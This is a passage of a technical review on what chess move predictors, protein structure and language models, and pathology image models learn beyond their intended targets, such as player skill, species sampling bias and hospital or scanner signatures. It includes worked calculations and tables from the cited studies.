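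To find out whether the network uses this information, Karvonen averaged its internal states over 2,000 games by strong players and 2,000 by weak ones, and subtracted one average from the other. This gives a "skill vector" that can be added to or subtracted from the network's states while it plays. The larger network played 5,000 games against Stockfish's weakest setting under each condition. Some games began from the normal position and others after 20 random moves. The table gives its scores, with a draw counting as half a win.

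| Start of the game | No change | Skill vector added | Skill vector subtracted |
|---|---|---|---|
| Normal position | 69.6% | 72.3% | 11.9% |
| After 20 random moves | 16.7% | 43.2% | 5.9% |

The drop after subtraction is weak evidence, because almost any damage to a network would make it play worse. The rise from 16.7% to 43.2% is much harder to explain as damage. According to Karvonen, 20 random moves look like the work of very weak players, so the network predicts more weak moves. The skill probe classified 99.4% of 4,000 randomly started games as low-skill, which supports this explanation. Adding the vector counteracts the low skill estimate, and the network recovers much of its ability. Adding the vector helps less from the normal starting position, possibly because the average rating in the training data, 1690, was already above the network's own level.

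The network therefore represents the players' skill and uses it, although nobody labelled skill during training. The experiment gives no sign that the network represents itself. Its task is to continue the record of a game between two players, and nothing in that task marks either player as the network. If it blunders, the blunder enters the record like any other move and could lead it to predict more blunders.

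### Why predicting moves rewards modelling the players

Suppose half of all players are strong and half are weak. In a certain kind of position, strong players find the right move 80% of the time and weak players 20%. A network that ignores skill can at best give the move a 50% probability.

Training penalises the network by −log₂ p, where p is the probability it gave to the move actually played. The average penalty for ignoring skill is 1 bit. If the network knew the player's skill, the average penalty would be

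−0.8 log₂ 0.8 − 0.2 log₂ 0.2 ≈ 0.72 bits.

Knowing the player's skill reduces the average number of bits needed to encode a move by 0.28. In general, this reduction equals the mutual information between the move and the player's skill, given the position. It is zero only if strong and weak players choose their moves with the same probabilities in every position.

A network can get most of this saving without being given a rating. Let x be the position, h the player's earlier moves, s the player's skill and m the next move. If the earlier moves matter only as evidence of skill, the best prediction is

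p(m | x, h) = Σₛ p(m | x, s) p(s | x, h).

If the player has already found the right move in one position of this kind, the odds are 4 to 1 that the player is strong. The probability that the player finds the next one is then 0.8 × 0.8 + 0.2 × 0.2 = 0.68. After three successes in a row, the odds are 64 to 1 and the probability is about 0.79, almost what it would be if the network were given the player's rating. Training favours anything that lowers the penalty, including an internal estimate of p(s | x, h).

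Real players with different ratings tend to choose different moves. McIlroy-Young and Kleinberg (2020), in *Aligning Superhuman AI with Human Behavior*, trained nine networks called Maia to predict human moves, each on players from one narrow band of ratings between 1100 and 1900. Each network predicted best near its own band. In later tests by Tang, Jiao and colleagues (2024), in *Maia-2*, the network for 1100-rated players predicted 51.5% of the moves of players rated up to 1600, but only 45.9% for players above 2000. The network for 1900-rated players predicted 48.5% and 53.2% for the same two groups.

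Earlier moves also carry information that a rating leaves out. Under the rules of chess, the current position (including castling rights and a record of repetitions) contains everything that matters for the rest of the game. But in *Chessformer*, Monroe, Eilender and colleagues (2026) found that their human-move predictor, Maia-3, became substantially more accurate when it received the last seven positions, even though it already had both players' ratings. They suggest that past moves reveal a player's plans and weaknesses. Some of the benefit may not come from modelling people, since McGrath and colleagues report that AlphaZero also does marginally better with a few past positions.

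*Transcendence* (Zhang, Zhu and colleagues, 2024) gives a formal account of prediction without this kind of inference. If a new player, drawn at random from k players, chose the move in every position, earlier moves would contain no information about who was moving next. The best prediction would then be the plain average of the players' move probabilities, (1/k) Σᵢ fᵢ(m | x), where fᵢ gives the probabilities for player i. In a real game, the same two people play from start to finish, so the network can give more weight to players who resemble them. The paper leaves that case to future work, but it reports that a map of the internal states of a network trained without ratings reflects the players' identity, though such a map is weaker evidence than a probe.

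The same paper describes a network trained only on games by players rated up to 1000. It played at a rating of about 1500 when it nearly always chose the most likely move. Different people make different mistakes, so the most popular move is often better than the one any particular player would choose.

The argument for modelling the players also applies to other human data, provided that people differ in ways that affect what they produce and that last long enough for earlier data to reveal them. The network that tracked whether an Amazon review was favourable had learned something about the reviewer in much the same way. The argument doesn't apply to AlphaZero's self-play games, because the same network plays both sides.

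### Maia-2: predicting a mistake without losing sight of the best move

Maia-2 receives the current position and a rating category for each player, from below 1100 to 2000 and above, so it doesn't have to infer skill. Tang and colleagues found that changing the rating of the player to move can change the predicted move in up to 22% of positions, while changing the opponent's rating does so in up to 6%. Programmers made the ratings an input, but the network had to learn how they affect the predicted move.

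When the network is given a low rating and predicts a bad move, it might have stopped representing what a beginner overlooks, or it might still represent it and predict the beginner's mistake anyway. In *Playing Dumb* (November 2026), Jiao, Eilender and colleagues tried to determine which happens. They collected about 1.15 million positions in which Maia-2 predicts a serious mistake at the lowest rating but the best move at some higher one. They also trained probes for 172 chess concepts, such as whether a knight attacks two more valuable pieces at once.

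The probes averaged about 96% accuracy at every rating. Probes trained at the highest rating still scored about 93% on the network's states at the lowest. A low rating therefore removed little information about these concepts, although it made the predicted moves far worse.

Jiao and colleagues then retrained only the output layer, which turns the network's final internal states into moves and contains 8.2% of its parameters. The share of positions in which the network chose the best move rose from 14.4% to 82.8% in the lowest band, for ratings below 1200. The rest of the network was unchanged, and the output layer can only reweight the final internal states, so those states already contained the information needed for the best move. Even an output layer trained only on states from the highest rating reached 80.0% in the lowest band.

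In another test, amplifying internal features associated with the relevant concept, without changing the output layer, raised the figure to 42.7%. Amplifying random features raised it only to 16.3%. The concepts can therefore influence the move at low ratings as well.

These results suggest that Maia-2 keeps its information about the position largely separate from its prediction of what a weaker player will do, much as a chess teacher can see a fork and still guess that a pupil will miss it. The separation comes partly from the design. Maia-2's first stage processes the board without receiving the ratings, so only the two later blocks could lose information when the rating is low.

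To recover strong moves, Jiao and colleagues trained a separate output layer for each of 71 concepts. For most ratings, these layers did worse than the original on positions involving other concepts. The researchers did not find one change that would make Maia-2 play well at every rating.

Their 172 concepts are all facts about the current board, and broader judgements may behave differently. Tang and colleagues had earlier found that Stockfish's overall evaluation became easier to recover from Maia-2 as the rating rose, while the ease of recovering simple facts, such as whether a player could capture the enemy queen, did not depend on the rating. At a low rating, the network may still represent which pieces are under attack but estimate less accurately who is winning.

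Ratings can also affect which layers of a model matter most, as well as the move it chooses. Litman (2026), in *Increasing Skill Level Recruits Deeper Attention Layers in a Frozen Chess Transformer*, switched off parts of a Maia-3 network one at a time, at ratings from 700 to 2500. As the rating rose, the parts that mattered most for a fork lay deeper, by an average of 0.5 to 0.9 layers in an eight-layer network. The same trend appeared for quiet moves and blunders.

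### Allie, thinking time and the clock

*Human-Aligned Chess with a Bit of Search* (Zhang, Jacob and colleagues, 2024) describes Allie, a program that also receives both players' ratings. Allie was trained on 91 million fast games to predict which move a person will play and how many seconds they will think first. Its predicted times correlated with the real ones at about 0.70. It also learned when people give up, resigning in 86.4% of the positions where a human player had resigned and in only 0.1% of the others.

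Allie uses its predictions of thinking time to decide how long to search. If it predicts that a person would think for twice as long, it explores twice as many continuations. In tests that included 2,412 human players, this version performed within 49 Elo points of its opponents' level on average. When the same average amount of search was spread evenly over all moves, the gap was 80 points, and with no search it was 127.

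The search also uses Allie's prediction of who will win, which it learned from the results of human games with the players' ratings as an input. In principle, Allie could choose a move because players with its opponent's rating usually lose from the resulting position, even if a master would draw. It would then be choosing the move partly for its effect on a particular kind of person.

Allie's inputs don't include the time left on the clock. Dziwniel and Lu (2026), in *Temporal Conditioning for Human Behavioral Cloning in Chess*, trained a network that receives both players' remaining time and the pace of recent moves. In positions where the player to move had less than 5% of their time left, people blundered on 11.6% of moves and the network on 11.4%. When Dziwniel and Lu kept the positions but changed the time inputs to indicate plenty of time, the network's blunder rate fell to 9.0%. People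 this short of time averaged 1.2 seconds per move. The network predicted 1.3 seconds, while a similar network without the time inputs predicted 3.1.

Dziwniel and Lu's network therefore uses time pressure as a variable for a temporary condition of the player, somewhat like tiredness. A planner with such a network might also control this condition, by predicting which of its moves would make the opponent think for a long time and choosing them to run down the opponent's clock. Dziwniel and Lu's network doesn't do this, because it predicts moves one at a time and doesn't plan.

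### What counts as a player

*Toward Modeling Player-Specific Chess Behaviors* (2026) points out that Maia and Maia-2 capture the general style of players at a given level, not that of an individual. According to *Matilda* (2026), another network learned to recognise individual players from their games with high accuracy. Fine-tuning Maia on one person's games made its predictions of that person's moves 4 to 5 percentage points more accurate, but required at least 5,000 games. A newer method, Maia4All, needs only about 20.

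Even a very good model of this kind represents a person only as a chess player. These models are trained on records of moves and results, and sometimes ratings and clock times. Other facts about a person can enter the model only by affecting those records. For example, a drunk player and a player talking on the phone might both appear as someone playing below their rating.

Training on these records doesn't push a network to represent the computer it runs on, or a person who could switch that computer off, because neither helps to predict the next move. Allie is a less clear case, because its training started from the weights of GPT-2, a language model trained on web pages, and traces of that text might survive. The networks that Karvonen trained started from random weights, with a vocabulary of the 32 characters needed to write down a chess game. They represent whether the players are strong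 or weak, but their training data contained no information about who could unplug the machine, unlike the training data of a language-model agent that plays chess through a computer.

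## Protein structure predictors: from protein chains to most biological molecules

A protein is a chain of amino acids that folds into a particular shape, and the shape largely determines what the protein does. Finding one shape in the laboratory takes months or years. *Highly accurate protein structure prediction with AlphaFold* (Jumper, Evans and colleagues, 2021) reports that biologists had determined the structures of about 100,000 proteins but had the amino acid sequences of billions. DeepMind's program AlphaFold 2 predicts the shape from the sequence.

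AlphaFold 2 predicts only the structures of protein chains. Its successors also cover DNA, RNA, drugs and metal ions, because their designers decided to include them. By contrast, nobody planned for the chess networks to learn about players' skill, or for protein models trained only on sequences to pick up information about which species biologists have studied most.

### What AlphaFold 2 takes in and gives out

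The main input is the protein's amino acid sequence. The program also searches databases for related proteins from other organisms and lines up their sequences position by position to make an alignment. If the structures of some relatives are known, it can use those as templates.

The related sequences help because positions that touch in the folded protein tend to change together. If a positively charged amino acid sits against a negatively charged one, a mutation that reverses one charge is more likely to survive if another mutation reverses the other. Two positions that vary together across species are therefore probably neighbours in the folded protein. Jumper and colleagues found that accuracy drops substantially when the alignment has fewer than about 30 sequences, and that more than about 100 add little.

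The network keeps one table for the aligned sequences and another with an entry for every pair of positions (i, j), and updates both through 48 blocks of layers. Distances in space must satisfy d(i, j) ≤ d(i, k) + d(k, j), so the network updates the entry for (i, j) using the entries for (i, k) and (k, j), for each third position k. A final module gives every amino acid a location and an orientation. The whole network then runs several more times on its own output.

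In 2020 AlphaFold 2 entered CASP14, a blind test on structures that experimenters had solved but not yet published. Its median backbone error was 0.96 ångströms, which is less than the width of a carbon atom (about 1.4 ångströms). The next best method had a median error of 2.8 ångströms.

To see how the structure takes shape inside the network, Jumper and colleagues froze the network and trained a separate output module, much like a probe, for each of its 48 blocks. One protein's final structure was already readable after the first few blocks, but the network kept rearranging the structure of a difficult coronavirus protein through nearly all 48.

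The output lists the coordinates of every atom except hydrogen, with a confidence score for each amino acid. *Characterizing the fragmentation of AlphaFold predictions* (2026) explains how the score works. It estimates a measure called LDDT, which compares a prediction with the experimental structure. For pairs of atoms that are close together in the experiment, let f(δ) be the fraction whose distance the prediction gets right to within δ ångströms. Then

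LDDT = [f(0.5) + f(1) + f(2) + f(4)] / 4.

If the four fractions are 40%, 70%, 90% and 100%, the LDDT is 75%, which counts as high confidence (very high starts at 90%). During training, part of the network learns to estimate this number from the network's final internal states. For a new protein, which has no experimental structure to compare with, the estimate serves as the confidence score.

To score AlphaFold's mistakes, the network only has to learn which stretches of protein tend to come out wrong. It can do this without representing itself, even though the mistakes are its own. The score applies to AlphaFold's output because engineers attached it there, and training gives the network no reason to mark that output as its own.

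AlphaFold 2 also has no input for temperature, acidity or the rest of the cell, and it outputs a static structure. It encodes how proteins are shaped but not how they move, so it is only partly a world model. It takes no actions, so none of its variables can be controllable.

AlphaFold also has no variable for the experimenters or laboratories that produced the structures it learned from. Those structures came from the Protein Data Bank (PDB), a public archive, and Jumper and colleagues write that AlphaFold predicts the structure "most likely to appear as part of a PDB structure". *A probabilistic view of protein stability, conformational specificity, and design* notes that the archive is biased toward proteins that crystallise. Laboratory methods therefore influence what AlphaFold learns.

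### Adding molecules by design

AlphaFold 2's predictions already reflected some molecules that it couldn't output. For one protein in CASP14, it placed the amino acids correctly around a zinc ion, though its output contains no zinc. It also accurately predicted the structures of proteins that fold only in the presence of haem, the iron-containing group that carries oxygen in blood. When a sequence implies that a protein holds an ion, the structure most likely to appear in the archive has room for that ion. A chemist could locate the zinc from the gap in AlphaFold 2's prediction.

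*Accurate structure prediction of biomolecular interactions with AlphaFold 3* (Abramson, Adler et al., 2024) describes a model that explicitly represents DNA, RNA, ions, small molecules such as drugs, and nearly everything else found in the PDB, and predicts their joint structure with proteins. The PDB already contained these molecules, but AlphaFold 2 described a structure by the orientations and side-chain angles of its amino acids, which doesn't work for a molecule like aspirin. AlphaFold 3 uses the coordinates of individual atoms, which any molecule has.

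It finds those coordinates using a method called diffusion. During training, the designers add random noise to known structures, and the network learns to recover the originals. It has to get the local chemistry right when there is a little noise, and the overall arrangement right when there is a lot. To make a prediction, it starts from random coordinates and removes the noise step by step.

The wider model, AlphaFold 3, was also more accurate on proteins alone. On a benchmark of small molecules, it placed about 81% within 2 ångströms of their true position, compared with 38% for the best earlier method, according to *Investigating whether deep learning models for co-folding learn the physics* (Masters, Mahmoud and Lill, 2025). But it predicts static structures. The protein cereblon is open on its own and closes around a drug, but AlphaFold 3 predicted the closed shape in both cases. In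 4.4% of the benchmark predictions, it produced a molecule with the wrong handedness, like a left glove in place of a right one.

AlphaFold 3 also tended to predict ordered structure for stretches of protein that have none. To counter this, Abramson and colleagues added predictions from an earlier AlphaFold version, which usually draws such stretches as long loops, to the training data. The earlier program therefore affected AlphaFold 3's output, but AlphaFold 3 has no variable for that program. AlphaFold 2 had also trained partly on predicted structures. A first version of the model predicted structures for about 350,000 sequences, and these made up three quarters of the final model's training examples. Training on them made AlphaFold 2 considerably more accurate but did not add a new kind of thing for it to model, because the predictions were only more protein structures.

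In February 2026 Isomorphic Labs, a drug-design company spun off from DeepMind, announced IsoDDE. Besides structures, it predicts how strongly a molecule binds to a protein and, from the protein's sequence alone, where a drug could bind. A structure alone doesn't show how strong the binding is, since two drugs can occupy the same pocket and one may come loose far more easily. Biochemists express the strength as a constant K. At a drug concentration c, a fraction c/(c + K) of the protein molecules have the drug attached, so a smaller K means stronger binding.

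Isomorphic Labs (2026) reports that IsoDDE more than doubled AlphaFold 3's accuracy on the complexes in the Runs N' Poses benchmark that were least like the training data. On 334 difficult antibody cases, it made 2.3 times as many high-quality predictions as AlphaFold 3 and 19.8 times as many as Boltz-2, an open model from the Massachusetts Institute of Technology. Boltz-2 could already predict binding strength, but IsoDDE beat every other deep-learning method at this on three public benchmarks. It could also beat physics-based calculations, which need an experimental structure to start from. In a check against known answers, IsoDDE used the sequence of cereblon to locate both the pocket where thalidomide binds and a hidden pocket that experimenters had only recently discovered.

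Isomorphic has explained little about how IsoDDE works. Scientific American's *‘An AlphaFold 4’—scientists marvel at DeepMind drug spin-off’s exclusive new AI* reports that the 27-page technical report, *Accurate Predictions of Novel Biomolecular Interactions with IsoDDE* (2026), offers "scant insight" into how others could match it. Mohammed AlQuraishi, a computational biologist at Columbia University, called the system a major advance but said "we know nothing of the details". Isomorphic's president, Max Jaderberg, credited a combination of computing power, data and algorithms. Diego del Alamo of the drug company Takeda noted that Isomorphic had sought access to companies' private structures, so outsiders can't tell how much those helped. Gabriele Corso, who co-developed Boltz-2, doubts that private data was essential.

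Without those details, outsiders can judge IsoDDE's ontology only by its reported tasks, which all concern molecules. No step from AlphaFold 2 to IsoDDE adds the patient who takes the drug, the chemist who makes it or the computer that runs the program. When it raised $5 billion in November 2026, Isomorphic Labs (2026) said it combines IsoDDE's models with "proprietary agents" that reason about biological systems. Those agents may represent people and machines, but their use of a structure predictor doesn't widen what the predictor itself represents.

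### Binding sites that should no longer bind

A model can cover many kinds of molecule and still represent them in a shallow way. It might place a drug by working out which atoms attract and repel each other, or it might have learned where proteins of the same family usually hold a molecule. Both methods give the same answer on ordinary proteins, so Masters and colleagues altered proteins to make the answers differ.

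The researchers tested four "co-folding" models (AlphaFold 3, RoseTTAFold All-Atom, Chai-1 and Boltz-1), which predict the structure of a protein and its partner together. Their main example was CDK2, a human enzyme that binds ATP, the molecule that supplies cells with energy. ATP is negatively charged, and positively charged amino acids help to hold it in place. The researchers replaced all 11 amino acids whose side chains touch ATP, in three ways. The first version used glycine, the smallest amino acid, to remove the contacts. The second used phenylalanine, which is bulky and oily, to fill the pocket. The third replaced each amino acid with one of very different size and polarity.

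As a physical check, they ran simulations that move the molecule in and out of the pocket and estimate how likely it is to stay bound.

| Binding site of CDK2 | Where the four models put ATP | Probability of binding in simulation |
|---|---|---|
| Unaltered | In the pocket, between 0.2 and 2.2 ångströms from its true position | 0.61 |
| Contacts removed | In the pocket, in much the same position | 0.42 |
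| Pocket filled | Entirely in the pocket (two models), or shifted but still drawn to it (two models) | 0.00 |
| Amino acids replaced by dissimilar ones | In the pocket, in much the same position | 0.00 |

Removing the contacts is the weakest of the three tests. In the simulation, ATP still bound 42% of the time because it kept some contacts with the protein's backbone, so a model that left ATP in place wasn't clearly wrong. The predictions in the last two rows are much harder to defend, and some of them had overlapping atoms, which is physically impossible.

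CDK2 with ATP was in the models' training data, but Masters and colleagues repeated the test on MEK1 with an inhibitor that was in none of the training sets. Three models again put the inhibitor in almost the same position after every alteration, while RoseTTAFold All-Atom got even the unaltered protein wrong. The researchers then ran AlphaFold 3 on 285 complexes from a standard benchmark. Among its more confident predictions, it put the molecule within 2 ångströms of its true position in 78% of the unaltered complexes and still put it there in 42% to 52% of the altered ones, so more than half of the originally correct positions remained.

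The models did somewhat better when the researchers changed the small molecule instead of the protein. They added methyl groups to glucose one at a time, which makes it bulkier and less able to form hydrogen bonds with its pocket. AlphaFold 3 and RoseTTAFold All-Atom gradually moved it out, while Boltz-1 kept it close to the original site even with all five groups added. Chai-1 moved it out after the first group. Masters and colleagues treat this as the expected response, but their own simulation gave glucose with one methyl group an 81% chance of staying bound, so Chai-1 seems to have moved it out too early. In another test, they replaced ATP's negatively charged tail with positively charged groups, which the positively charged pocket should repel. AlphaFold 3 and Boltz-1 moved the molecule only partly out, and only when its charge reached +3, while Chai-1 and RoseTTAFold All-Atom hardly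 moved it.

Masters and colleagues suggest why the models failed on altered proteins. After 11 substitutions, the database search very likely finds the same relatives and templates, because they are still the closest matches. Most of the input is then unchanged, and so is the prediction. This would also help explain why some models responded to changes in glucose, which has no alignment of relatives, though the researchers did not test that directly. Simple memorisation doesn't explain everything, since they found no link between the number of similar training examples and how strongly a prediction responded to the changes.

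The experiment changed the pocket's chemistry in the input and showed that this chemistry has only a weak effect on where the molecule is placed. The prediction often stayed the same when it should have changed. The predictions were compared with simulations rather than laboratory measurements, but ATP almost certainly should not stay in a pocket packed with 11 oily rings.

The models have still learned regularities that agree with physics. AlphaFold 2 predicts hydrogen bonds correctly, although its designers gave it no scoring rule for them. Abramson and colleagues take AlphaFold 3's gains on antibodies as a sign that such models can capture the chemistry and physics of some interactions without relying on evolutionary relatives. IsoDDE's reported results on unfamiliar complexes also make it less likely that the model is only recalling training examples. But a model could place drugs well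 in new natural pockets and still place a drug in a familiar pocket as before after someone has destroyed that pocket.

### Which species the databases contain

Protein language models learn from sequences alone. Designers commonly hide some of the amino acids in a sequence and train the network to predict them from the rest. The trained network can assign a likelihood to any sequence, and biologists often use this likelihood as a rough guide to whether a protein will work.

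Ding and Steinhardt (2024), in *Protein language models are biased by unequal sequence sampling*, found that these likelihoods are systematically higher for proteins from some species, whatever the protein. They traced this largely to the unequal numbers of sequences from different species in the databases. According to Valence Labs' summary of the paper, species explained between 26% and 69% of the variation in likelihood, depending on the model, after controlling for the type of protein.

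A simplified calculation shows where the bias comes from. Suppose a protein has two versions that work equally well, x_A in one group of species and x_B in another, and neither version occurs in the other group. If w_A and w_B are the two groups' shares of the training data, and each version is equally typical of its own group, a model that matches the data gives

log₂ p(x_A) − log₂ p(x_B) = log₂(w_A / w_B).

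If the database contains 100 times as many sequences from the first group, that group's version of the protein scores about 6.6 bits higher, even though it is no better. Real models predict hidden amino acids instead of scoring whole sequences this way, but the imbalance in the database biases their predictions in the same direction.

According to the review *The Role of AI-Driven De Novo Protein Design*, public databases over-represent laboratory species, pathogens, sequences related to humans, and protein families that are easy to test, which tends to steer the proteins that models generate toward these groups. This can be a problem for someone who wants an enzyme that survives boiling water, because the organisms that have one may be rare in the databases.

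A sequence can also get a high likelihood for reasons other than its species or function. Kantroo, Wagner and Machta (2025), in *In-Context Learning can distort the relationship between sequence likelihoods and biological fitness*, gave a protein language model two copies of a random sequence in a row. The model became almost certain of every amino acid, because it could look up each hidden one in the other copy.

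Other researchers have found traces of where a protein comes from in the models' internal states. Tule, Foley and Bodén (2025), in *Do protein language models learn phylogeny?*, trained probes to predict the evolutionary distance between two related proteins, and could broadly recover the distances from less than 10% of the neurons they examined. Bigot, Bhasin and colleagues (2026), in *Viral Proteins Reveal Geometry of Protein Language Models*, found that a linear classifier can separate viral proteins from others, although viruses are under-represented in the training data.

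Many systems that predict whether two proteins interact take their inputs from a protein language model. *Protein Language Models are Accidental Taxonomists* (Hallee, Peleg and colleagues, 2025) points out that in the data for this task, the true pairs almost always come from one species, while the randomly assembled false pairs almost always come from two. A system can therefore score well by checking whether the species match, without learning anything about interactions. The paper shows that the language models' internal states contain enough information about species for a system to use this shortcut.

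### A trace of scientists' choices

The species bias also contains information about people. A group's share of the database depends on how common it is in nature and how often biologists chose to sequence it. Someone who knew how common each group is could estimate which organisms biologists preferred by comparing those figures with the model's likelihoods. MuZero's values would similarly contain indirect information about an unreliable power supply.

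No one has shown that a protein language model represents the scientists themselves. To show this, researchers would have to find an internal variable that differs, for example, between a protein that is common in the database because it matters to medicine and one that is equally common because it is abundant in the oceans. Changing that variable would also have to change the model's output. Training on sequences does little to encourage such a variable, because once the model has identified the species and the protein family, the reason somebody sequenced the protein would hardly help it predict a hidden amino acid. In the chess networks, by contrast, the player's skill did help to predict the next move.

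Laboratories add chemicals to make proteins crystallise, and these chemicals can end up in the archived structures. They may be the closest AlphaFold 3 comes to representing an experimenter. Abramson and colleagues excluded the standard ones from the model's predictions. A model that did predict them would represent a chemical in a crystal without needing to represent the person who added it.

It is easier to inspect what a model covers when its designers widened it deliberately than when it widened as a by-product of training. AlphaFold 3's designers had to choose a format for DNA and ions and then measure how well the model predicted them, so their paper lists the kinds of molecule it covers. Protein language models had no such list, and researchers found the species information only by looking for it. Others found in the same way that image models of tissue had learned to recognize which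 hospital a slide came from. Shaw, Love and McWhite (2025), in *Evaluating Pretrained Protein Language Model Embeddings as Proxies for Functional Similarity*, consider it inevitable that models trained on these databases learn patterns that reflect uneven sampling. Once someone has noticed which groups are missing, designers can reduce the effect by giving rare groups more weight or by adding sequences collected from soil and seawater.

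## Pathology image models, which learn to recognise hospitals and scanners

To check tissue for cancer, a hospital laboratory cuts a thin slice, mounts it on a glass slide and stains it pink and purple so that the cells show up. A scanner then makes a large digital image of the slide. Companies and universities train image models on thousands or millions of these scans, and other developers use the models to build programs that detect tumours or predict how a patient will respond to a drug.

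Pathology image models are meant to represent tissue and disease, but they also pick up how each laboratory prepares and scans its slides, just as protein language models pick up which species biologists have sequenced most. A simple classifier can often identify the hospital a sample came from using a model's internal states, and can do so more accurately than it can identify the organ.

### Training without labels

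A scanned slide is too large for a network to process at once, so researchers cut it into small square tiles. The model turns each tile into an embedding, a list of hundreds or thousands of numbers. A developer with a few labelled examples can then train a small classifier on the embeddings, for instance to separate tumours from normal tissue.

The model learns without labels, because expert labelling is slow and expensive. The review *Foundation Models in Medical Imaging* (2025) describes several ways to do this. In contrastive learning, the network learns to match two altered versions of one image, such as two crops, when they are mixed with versions of other images. DINO, the method behind most pathology models, trains a "student" network to give the same output for one version of an image as a "teacher" network gives for another. Other methods hide part of an image and train the network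 to fill it in.

None of these methods specifies which features of an image matter medically. Laboratories differ in their staining protocols, dye concentrations, scanners and tissue processing. According to *A protocol for evaluating robustness to H&E staining variation in computational pathology*, these differences change the stain's colour and intensity, and can also alter the shapes visible in the tissue.

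### The robustness index

To find out which kind of information dominates, de Jong, Marcus and Teuwen (2025), in *Current Pathology Foundation Models are unrobust to Medical Center Differences*, compared ten publicly available models. They used 2,000 tiles from five medical centres and five types of cancer, each from a different organ. For every tile, they found the k = 50 tiles with the most similar embeddings, called its nearest neighbours. Their robustness index is

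R = (neighbours with the same cancer type) / (neighbours from the same medical centre),

with both counts added up over all the tiles.

For example, with k = 5, the neighbours of a breast tile from hospital A might be two breast tiles and two colon tiles from A, and one breast tile from hospital B. Three neighbours share its cancer type and four share its hospital, so the index for this tile alone would be 3/4, or 0.75.

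Only one model, Virchow2, scored above 1. The table gives the results for five of the ten, along with the accuracy of simple linear classifiers trained on their embeddings. (Virchow2's accuracies are for the shorter of its two embeddings.)

| Model | Robustness index | Accuracy for cancer type | Accuracy for medical centre |
|---|---|---|---|
| Phikon-v2 | 0.74 | 83.0% | 99.3% |
| Phikon | 0.84 | 82.9% | 98.7% |
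| UNI | 0.88 | 71.3% | 95.6% |
| UNI2-h | 0.93 | 75.4% | 96.0% |
| Virchow2 | 1.2 | 78.6% | 95.7% |

These classifiers predicted the medical centre more accurately than the cancer type for all ten models. Phikon-v2 gave the most accurate predictions of cancer type and had the lowest index in the table. De Jong and colleagues therefore question whether some of the accuracy on cancer comes from recognising the centre, in which case that accuracy might not carry over to a new hospital.

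Even an index of 1 doesn't show that a model ignores the hospital. In this dataset, two random tiles are as likely to share a cancer type as a medical centre (about 21% each), so a model that arranged the tiles at random would score about 1.

The researchers also traced the errors of classifiers that give each tile the most common label among its neighbours in embedding space, which shows exactly which neighbours caused a mistake. For breast and colon cancer, which had data from all five centres, about a fifth of the misleading neighbours would come from the tile's own centre by chance. For Phikon-v2, more than 95% of the closest ones did. Its embeddings placed breast tiles near colon tiles from the same hospital, so the classifier labelled them colon. All the models made errors of this kind more often than chance would predict.

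### Twenty models and a score for every tile

Kömen, de Jong and colleagues went on to test 20 models on about 100,000 tiles from 34 medical centres, in a study published by *Nature Communications* in June 2026. Their revised index ignores neighbours that share both the tissue class and the hospital, or neither. It uses only SO, the number of neighbours with the same class from another hospital, and OS, the number with another class from the same hospital:

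RI = SO / (SO + OS).

In the example above, SO is 1 and OS is 2, so the revised index is 0.33. The index runs from 0 to 1, and a value of 0.5 means the two influences are equal, so its values aren't comparable with the earlier ones.

*PANDA-PLUS-Bench* (Ebbert and Della Corte, 2025) cites scores between 0.463 and 0.877 from an earlier version of the study. It also cites a correlation of 0.692 between a model's robustness and the amount of data it was trained on. BIFOLD, the Berlin institute where part of the team works, reports that models trained on text as well as images were among the best. Correcting the stain colours and the embeddings afterwards reduced hospital-driven errors but did not eliminate them.

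An average over many tiles can hide the ones on which a model does badly. In July 2026 Grisi, van der Laak and Litjens (2026), in *A distributional robustness margin for pathology foundation models*, therefore gave every tile its own score,

margin = (d_OS − d_SO) / (d_OS + d_SO),

where d_SO is the average distance to the five nearest tiles of the same class from other hospitals, and d_OS is the average distance to the five nearest tiles of other classes from the same hospital. If these distances are 0.2 and 0.3, the margin is 0.1/0.5, or 0.2. A negative margin means that the tiles from the same hospital are closer, even though they show a different kind of tissue.

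On Camelyon, a set of lymph-node tiles from two Dutch hospitals, Virchow2 had a median margin of 0.20, but 12.9% of its margins were zero or negative. For Hibou-L, 99.3% were. None of the 20 models was robust on every tile in any of the three main datasets. Training on more data did not guarantee robustness. Hibou-L was trained on more than a million slides, while Midnight-12k, which had the best median margin on the other two datasets, was trained on about 12,000. One of those two datasets overlaps with Midnight-12k's training data.

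### Why training rewards recognising the scanner

Suppose a network has to match one crop of a tile with another crop of the same tile among 100 candidates, ten from each of ten hospitals. A network that cannot tell the candidates apart gives the right one a probability of 1/100, for a penalty of log₂ 100, or about 6.6 bits. If it recognises only the hospital, it can rule out 90 candidates, which halves the penalty to log₂ 10, or about 3.3 bits, even though the network has learned nothing about tissue. A network that also recognises tissue gains less from recognising the hospital, but still gains something whenever several candidates show similar tissue.

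The other training methods also encourage models to learn features of the stain and scanner. Two crops of a tile share a stain and a scanner, so recognising either helps a DINO student predict the teacher's output. A network that fills in hidden areas must reproduce the stain's shade of pink. Developers can randomly alter colours during training to make the stain less useful, but this does not directly address differences in resolution or image compression between scanners.

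If this explanation is right, removing the incentive should weaken the effect. *Contrastive fine-tuning against stain and scanner bias improves robustness and downstream performance* (2026) describes a method, SPECTRA, that does this. It uses PLISM, a public collection whose makers stained neighbouring slices of 46 kinds of human tissue in 13 ways and scanned every version on seven machines. The network receives a tile with one combination of stain and scanner, and has to find the same spot of tissue among 900 tiles that all share a different combination. Recognising the scanner doesn't help, because it is the same for every candidate.

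The SPECTRA team fine-tuned seven models in this way, and their scores on the revised index rose from between 0.47 and 0.86 to between 0.84 and 0.91. This supports the explanation but doesn't isolate it, because SPECTRA does more than remove an incentive. It also rewards the network for giving the same tissue similar embeddings on different scanners. The team used the index to choose which version of each model to keep, which may have raised the scores slightly.

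Filiot, Thaeter and colleagues (2026), in *Robustifying pathology foundation models via fine-tuning*, had reported a similar improvement in July. Their fine-tuning raised the average index of ten models from 0.72 to 0.87, though they did not publish the training objective or the data. They also clustered Phikon-v2's embeddings of Camelyon tiles and measured how well the clusters matched the tiles' hospitals and whether the tiles contained cancer, on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement. Fine-tuning lowered the hospital score from 0.46 to 0.01 and raised the cancer score from 0.00 to 0.67, although none of these hospitals had supplied slides for the fine-tuning.

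De Jong and colleagues had doubted that anyone could cleanly remove the hospital's influence after training. Hospitals treat different groups of patients, so information about the hospital overlaps with information about disease. But after fine-tuning to remove this influence, Filiot and colleagues' models generally got better at medical tasks such as grading tumours and predicting gene activity, though one model did slightly worse on each of two benchmarks. Most of what the fine-tuning removed seems to have been noise for those tasks.

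### When the hospital affects the diagnosis

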